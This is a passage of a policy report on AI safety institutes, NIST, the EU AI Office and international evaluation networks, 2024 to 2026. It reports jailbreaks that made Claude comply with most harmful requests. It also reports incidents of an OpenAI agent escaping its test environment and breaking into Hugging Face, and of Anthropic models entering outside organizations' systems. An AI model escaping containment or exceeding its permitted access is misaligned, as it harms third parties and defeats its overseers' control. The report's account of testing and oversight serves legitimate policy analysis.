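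This draft was more specific than the risk framework of 2023, and it gave developers reasons to think about dangerous abilities before training a model. But NIST again left each developer to decide how much risk was acceptable. A second draft in January 2025 added appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, as well as advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host models.

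### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate, legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive access to major new models before and after release, and do joint research with the companies on assessing and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

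The companies had good reasons to sign. Technology companies had been pushing for voluntary oversight, according to the AFP report in SpaceDaily, *OpenAI and Anthropic to share AI models with US government* (2024). A working voluntary arrangement would also be an argument against laws such as the bill California's legislature was considering to make some safety measures compulsory, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned as background.

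### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Within months, the institutes ran their first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Developers have since released far more capable models, but the results still show what two governments could learn at the time about an unreleased model.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Claude in four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. In the second exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared o1 with all four of these models but did not test safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other interpret the results. Experts from the National Security Agency and other agencies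 helped US AISI with the o1 exercise, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent that could use software tools to work through a task. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the tools. The model proposed an action, such as a command, and the program ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests.

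In a typical cyber challenge, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, since an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again. UK AISI also rated the difficulty of its challenges. "Apprentice" level corresponds to one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, and "technical non-expert" to someone like a software engineer with little or no security knowledge.

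| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
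| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine learning test, an unimproved model scores zero and the best human result scores 100 percent. One summary in the o1 report gives the model's apprentice score as 46 percent, but the detailed results and NIST's web page both give 36 percent.

Most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The first exercise had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so Claude's lead of 36 to 29 percent is a difference of one task. The institutes also retested the upgraded Claude as a comparison model for o1, with slightly different tasks and limits. Its apprentice score rose from 36 to 46 percent, and its machine learning score fell from 57 to 49 percent.

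The clearest new ability was o1's skill in cryptography. It solved every public cyber challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three cryptographic ones that none of them solved. But no model, including o1, solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also tested how much help Claude needed when it failed. In one challenge, Claude could not write a working attack even after testers gave it the correct strategy and some skeleton code. This helps in judging uplift, because a human attacker can supply a missing idea but may not be able to write the code.

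### Biology and safeguards

US AISI tested the models on biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software, and about as well as the experts on reading tables. It did significantly worse than them on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and planning the cloning of DNA. The model o1 did worse than the experts in every category except tables, though it matched them on cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 trials.

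Multiple-choice questions can overstate the ability of a model that is good at eliminating wrong answers. US AISI therefore rewrote 200 of the sequence questions for the o1 exercise so that models had to produce the answer themselves, and scores generally fell. Some of the o1 answers marked wrong were off by only one, such as a length of 380 instead of 379.

These tests did not measure whether Claude or o1 could help someone make a biological weapon, because the questions did not cover weapons and no one used the models in a laboratory. US AISI wrote that studies of people doing real laboratory work with AI assistance would be better evidence. UK AISI ran its own biological tests but did not publish the findings.

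The results on safeguards were the most worrying. Testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. One jailbreak that UK AISI had developed for the older Claude worked unchanged on the upgraded version. Claude complied with 78 percent of harmful requests from a public test set on a single attempt, and with 98 percent when testers could try five times. Under the attack, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 percent, so a jailbroken Claude was about as capable as before.

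For these chat requests, the graders checked only whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct, so the percentages overstate how much useful help an attacker would have received. In a separate test of harmful multi-step tasks, a simple template raised Claude's compliance from 13 to 84 percent. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined user. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks also got past the safeguards in most of US AISI's test cases, and that earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems.

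### Objections at the time

The institutes' scores are best read as a lower limit on what the models could do. The institutes said only that they had access for "a limited period", and they warned that real users would probably find ways to get more out of the models and to bypass Claude's safeguards more thoroughly. More messages alone might not have helped Claude much, since cutting the limit from 100 to 50 reduced its success rate on the American cyber challenges by less than one percentage point. But o1 kept solving additional challenges as the number of messages grew. The early version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools, and the British cyber team tried only one type of agent software.

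Testers had limited access as well as limited time. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about the June model, criticized the access that Anthropic had given UK AISI and pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters. A tester who cannot remove the safeguards may mistake a model's refusal for an inability. This was less of a problem for o1, because the tested version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version.

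A more basic weakness was that testing depended on the developers' consent. Only two companies had signed, and either could have stopped cooperating. Defenders of the agreements could reply that the realistic alternative in 2024 was no early access. The joint report also included an embarrassing finding about Anthropic's safeguards, which is evidence against the fear that a tester who depends on consent will withhold bad results. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic was unusually willing to cooperate. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that it had also invited METR, a private evaluation group, to assess the model.

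The safety institutes could not stop a release, even if their tests found serious problems. Anthropic saw the initial findings on Claude before launch and released the model anyway. The public report on Claude came four weeks after the model's release, and the one on o1 came 13 days after. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results on Claude showed "significant shortcomings" in biology and safeguards. The institutes warned readers not to treat their findings as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

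The best reply is that a delay would have achieved little in these two cases. Claude and o1 were mostly about as capable as models already on the market, which also had weak safeguards. A criminal who could not use the new Claude could have used the old one, which was even easier to jailbreak with UK AISI's main attack. This argument depends on the new model being similar to its competitors. If a model were far ahead of them in a dangerous field, breakable safeguards would be a serious reason to delay its release. In 2024, no federal agency was responsible for making that decision.

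Other critics thought the government was already doing too much. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, saying it hindered innovation. The order's reporting duty cannot have been a heavy burden in money or time. It applied to a handful of companies that could afford enormous training runs, the reports were confidential, and nobody had to wait for an answer before releasing a model.

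The objection to the method was stronger, because Biden had used a defense law to create a duty that Congress had never debated, and the Commerce Department could have extended it to smaller companies by lowering the threshold. The law expressly allows the government to demand reports, so the duty was easier to defend than a licensing system would have been. But the duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule. The two institutes continued to cooperate, and UK AISI reports that they jointly assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in 2026.

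## 2024 to 2026: Institutes in other countries and the EU's AI Office

Unlike the United States and Britain, the European Union gave one body, the AI Office, both the staff to test AI models and the legal power to act on the results. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office as one of its own departments in early 2024. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, and private standards bodies write the technical details.

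The AI Office is independent of the companies it supervises but not of politics. It is part of the European Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy and wants European companies to use more AI. Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Officials who want to act against an American model need the approval of commissioners who also have to deal with such threats.

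### Duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

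The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the European threshold but fell well below the American one. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This partly makes up for compute being a poor measure of danger, because officials can designate a small model with alarming abilities.

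The AI Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. Independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

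Under the safety chapter, a developer must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and usually bring in outside evaluators. The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

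The developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk, as it does under NIST's framework. But the AI Office can challenge that choice.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests for information. Companies therefore have a practical reason to sign, even though they can comply with the law in other ways.

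### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can begin with a "structured dialogue" in which a company explains its tests and safeguards. If the company offers promises, the Commission can make them legally binding. If a serious risk remains, the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph put 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

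The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission's testers can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder their work. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch what the testers try.

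This goes far beyond what the American and British institutes had when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and examine their contracts for at least the previous twelve months. This is a useful safeguard because the few people who can test frontier models often work for the companies that make them.

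A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach of the law and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. No American federal agency had a comparable power when the AI Office gained it.

The AI Office may have too few staff. According to Soares, it had 145 in July 2026, but only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional employees as part of the launch of enforcement, but Soares reported that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for general-purpose models alone.

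### What the Commission has done with them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

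In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organizations during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

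In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the two incidents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

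These are the first cases to test the limits of the AI Act, which may not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which favors the companies. But a developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce that risk, and it is hard to see how it could do this while ignoring a break-in by its own agent. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the act, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the act is irrelevant.

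By late November, the only formal enforcement steps against model developers that the Commission had made public were requests for information. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. After less than four months, it is too early to call the Commission timid. Christoph notes that the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

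### European standards and why they ran late

The AI Act has different rules for "high-risk" systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The invented hospital's model for ranking emergency patients would also count as high-risk. The law requires risk management, accuracy and human oversight but leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

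Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, do this through a joint committee called JTC 21. Experts from more than 20 countries take part, including some from companies, universities and consumer groups. A working group drafts a standard, and national standards bodies collect public comments and vote on it. Once CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the European Commission checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains.

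The citation creates a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company can ignore the standard, but then it must show by other means that it complies. Private committees therefore have much more influence under this law than NIST has when it publishes a framework, although the Commission can reject their work.

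In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the committee's explanation for the delay: the subject was new and technically complex, consensus took time, and many experts had never drafted a standard. The committee had also started work more than a year before the EU finished the law the standards were meant to support.

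In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also planned to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation and first vote went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any remaining comments would then wait for the next version. This saved time but gave critics less chance to change a draft. One group, whose complaint went to the European Ombudsman, had already questioned the Commission in January 2025 about transparency rules and the mix of experts on the committee.

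The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its rules for how companies organize quality management, which cover documentation, responsibilities and control over a system's whole life. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The hospital's supplier could use it to prove that it has a proper process for finding and correcting errors, but a quality management standard does not set a limit on how many urgent patients a model may miss.

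By then EU lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cited late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. It delayed the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws by one year, to 2 August 2028.

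The same regulation weakened a duty to make sure staff understand AI, and it let all small and medium-sized companies use simplified quality management. But it banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, including those built into the largest online platforms. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

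The delay was defensible, since companies would otherwise have had to pay lawyers and consultants to guess what the law required. But it also showed a weakness of the European method of tying laws to consensus standards, because a slow committee can postpone a law's protection without anyone voting against it. The rules on general-purpose models avoided this problem because they relied on a code of practice instead of standards, and the code needed no vote by national standards bodies.

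### Institutes without enforcement powers

Most other governments that created AI safety institutes followed the British model of a technical body that advises and tests. None of the institutes below received the power to fine a company or block a model.

| Country | Founded | Host | National rules | Stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | 2025 law to promote AI, without penalties | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
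| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Voluntary frameworks | Methods for testing AI |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development department | A bill on AI lapsed in January 2025 | Safety research |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Testing and support for safety policy |
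| India | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, with universities and other partners | Voluntary guidelines of 2025 | Safety tools for Indian languages and conditions |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | EU AI Act | Coordination of existing test bodies |

The institutes' budgets are small by the AI industry's standards. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. In 2022, Singapore gave S$50 million to the Digital Trust Centre, which later became the country's safety institute. India set aside about 200 million rupees (roughly $2.4 million) for the whole safety program of its national AI mission. France created no new legal entity and relies on four existing organizations, including its cybersecurity agency and national testing laboratory.

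South Korea came closest to the European approach. Its AI Basic Act gives the safety institute a legal basis and makes developers responsible for managing the risks of very large models. The implementing decree set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, which matches Biden's order rather than the EU's rules. The science ministry, not the institute, can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year. That is a trivial amount for a large developer, so its reputation and its other dealings with the ministry are probably stronger reasons to comply.

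Singapore chose not to pass a general AI law. Its institute belongs to a university and works on tests that companies can use voluntarily, which suits a small country that wants to attract foreign AI companies and has little hope of dictating terms to them. It has gained influence by doing technical work that other countries can use. It led much of the joint testing by the international network of institutes and hosts the network's 2026 guidance for outside evaluators. If a developer ignores a bad result, though, the institute can do little except tell people about it. South Korea's institute, by contrast, can pass its findings to a ministry with legal powers, though the fines are modest.

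China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading universities and research organizations launched in February 2025. It represents Chinese experts internationally and brings together its members' research, but it does not license models or enforce rules.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, does have such powers. Companies must pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. A technical document of February 2024, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets the kind of numerical limits that NIST avoided. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People must review the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 and find at least 90 percent of them acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it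 should not answer. These limits are easy to check, but the document counts political speech that threatens the state as a danger alongside discrimination and privacy violations, so a high score partly measures how well a model censors political speech.

### The international network and its joint tests

Nine governments and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". The network cannot bind its members or AI developers. China and India were not founding members and were not on the list of members in July 2026.

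The network used its joint tests mostly to study testing methods. If laboratories in two countries give the same model different scores, a government cannot tell whether the model is unsafe or someone made a mistake.

In a first trial in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B's general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model. This mattered because governments had begun to compare models by differences of a few percentage points.

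Singapore led the next exercise, which covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Teams translated more than 6,000 prompts in all and gave them to two open-weight models. The prompts tested how the models handled privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language also reviewed them.

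Safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and were often somewhat weaker outside English. The automated grader and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed. A government that relies on English tests, or on automated grading in other languages, can overestimate how well a model's safeguards work. The tests covered only two models, which is too few to show how large this problem is across the industry, and both models are now old.

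In 2025 the network turned to testing agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks. The teams used the exercise to study testing methods, not to rank models. An agent's final result can mislead. If it fails to commit fraud, it may have refused, or it may have tried and got stuck, so testers have to read the record of its actions. Results from the American and British cyber tests of 2024, which mainly counted solved challenges, can mislead in the same way.

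In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The new name reflected a focus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It also dropped the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes that year.

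The new name describes the joint tests more accurately, and all ten members stayed. But the network also changed how it justified its work. NAAIMES (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators, presents better measurement as a way to support "trusted adoption of advanced AI". The American center also had political aims, which NIST says include promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence". The network may have survived the change of government in Washington because members who disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. UK AISI reports that the members met again in Seoul in 2026.

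### Do developers give regulators less access?

Supporters of voluntary institutes argue that they get better access than regulators because a developer can show them a flaw without risking a fine. This seemed true in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organizations. The British institute tested it almost immediately. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, talked with Anthropic but had no direct access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission said in May it had been trying for weeks to get access, without success.

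But the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the comparison is mostly between the British institute, which had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, and several authorities that had no established relationship with the company. Fear of the EU's future powers may have played a part, but OpenAI faced the same law and still offered the Commission access to a cyber model in May (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

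Access improved after the powers took effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to it within about a week. ENISA began testing a later version of Mythos that month, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The new powers were not the only cause, because Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the Commission could compel it. ENISA cannot fine AI developers under the act. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration ENISA received, and safeguards in a configuration can hide what a model can do.

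Voluntary access also proved unreliable. Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that a trusted institute can see a model earlier. The AI Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market, while an institute with voluntary access can test it weeks before. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos at first. For models on the EU market, the Commission has stronger formal powers than a voluntary institute, because it can demand the weights and punish a refusal. By late November 2026 it had not publicly used its power to demand weights, so it was still unclear whether a developer would comply.

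## January to July 2025: The United States puts competitiveness first

In January 2025, as the EU prepared to enforce its new duties for AI developers, President Trump removed the main federal duty on American developers. Over the next six months, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, told it to study Chinese competitors, and let it keep testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The revocation and the order on dominance

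Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda canceled by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening paragraphs criticize Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate but give no reason for revoking his order on AI.

The reporting requirement for developers of the largest models ended immediately. The Commerce Department's proposed rule on quarterly reports no longer had an executive order to support it, and agencies were no longer instructed to make parts of NIST's risk framework mandatory for critical infrastructure.

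Most of NIST's own work survived because it did not depend on Biden's order. The 2020 act is the legal basis for the risk framework, and anyone could still use the Generative AI Profile. Fortune (2025) noted that the revocation did not close the AI Safety Institute either. The institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so they created no legal duty for the revocation to end.

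Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy. His 2019 order had used the milder word "leadership" and told agencies to reduce barriers to safe testing. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the new order, uses the word "safe" only in the title of Biden's order. Trump also wanted AI systems to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not define either term.

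The order started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of AI dominance, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant exemptions in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. NIST's guidance was already voluntary for companies, so the review had little to remove there.

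### Vance in Paris

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit. He said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Spectator's *Read* quotes him as also saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Vance made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' preferred choice, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to be free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs for American workers. In addition, he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

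His best argument was that regulation favors incumbents. A large company can pay lawyers to comply with the EU's privacy law, for example, while a small one faces ongoing costs or the risk of huge fines. Rules that apply to every business do have this problem. But the argument was weak against Biden's reporting requirement, which did not cover startups or graduate students, and it did not apply to the AI Safety Institute, which made no rules.

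The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. The administration also left the institute's staff out of its delegation, and the institute had lost its director earlier that month, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Britain renamed its institute the same month, replacing "safety" with "security".

### Staff, money and wording at NIST

On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research. Heavy losses were likely at the AI Safety Institute because it was only about a year old. Axios described it as "gutted", and Fortune called it "effectively done for".

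NIST actually dismissed far fewer people. On 3 March, it dismissed 73 probationary employees, of whom 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

But NIST then shrank in other ways. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), more than 700 people left in 2025, about a fifth of the roughly 3,400 employees Fortune reported in February. Only about 80 used the administration's deferred resignation program, which paid people for several months after they agreed to leave. Some of the others would have retired or changed jobs anyway, so the cuts do not explain the whole loss.

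The losses affected work that AI testing depends on. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that the laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption had lost 89 jobs. In one round of departures, the Computer Security Division lost group leader David Ferraiolo and about ten others. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that he expected NIST to produce less research that industry could use. In June 2025, NIST's director, chief financial officer, chief counsel and head of standards coordination were also all acting officials (NIST, 2025).

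The administration also wanted to cut NIST's budget. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) put the proposed cut at $325 million and reported that the White House justified it as ending support for a "radical climate agenda". The proposal did not appear to mention the AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) gave a larger figure, about $628 million, because it compared the request with the 2024 budget, which included $222.8 million for projects chosen by members of Congress.

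Congress rejected most of the administration's proposed cut to NIST's research. The administration had requested $707.2 million for research and development in the 2026 fiscal year, 17 percent less than the year before. Congress approved $843.9 million, a cut of less than 2 percent, according to NIST (2026). Congress may not protect this funding again in 2027. The administration requested $729.2 million for the same laboratory programs, and the House's draft budget would provide slightly less, $725.4 million, as NIST (2026) reported in June.

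NIST also changed what it asked of outside researchers. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a March 2025 WIRED article reposted by the EMEA Tribune, a new agreement for organizations working with the institute removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The agreement also dropped work on labeling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

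Researchers could tell from the new agreement which proposals the agency would welcome, although it did not by itself stop any experiments. NIST's 2019 study of face recognition, which found large differences in error rates between demographic groups, was fairness research, though NIST did not call it that. "Ideological bias" is harder to measure than a false match between two photos, because people first have to agree on which answer is neutral. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) reported that the directive raised questions about how politics would shape research at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

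### The Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained inside NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its functions:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
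- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security.
- Compare American systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws, backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
- Develop and run tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
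- Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The second function resembles the old institute's testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute had already worked with the National Security Agency and other departments. Studying competitors and opposing foreign regulation gave CAISI a more openly commercial and political role than the old institute had.

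The list leaves out bias, discrimination, privacy and synthetic content. It also leaves out AI systems escaping human control, a danger named in Biden's order. The word "demonstrable" suggests that CAISI should wait for evidence before studying a risk. NIST had already shown similar caution under Biden, when it left "speculative risks" out of its July 2024 Generative AI Profile.

The institute had never set a standard that developers had to meet, although Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," referring to censorship and regulation that he thought had been presented as national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change at the institute more accurately, as a stronger focus on the potential of commercial AI alongside continued evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities.

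The ambition to dominate international standards was unrealistic if Lutnick meant formal standards, because the United States has only one vote in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. The United States could still gain influence by developing good tests that other countries chose to use.

### America's AI Action Plan

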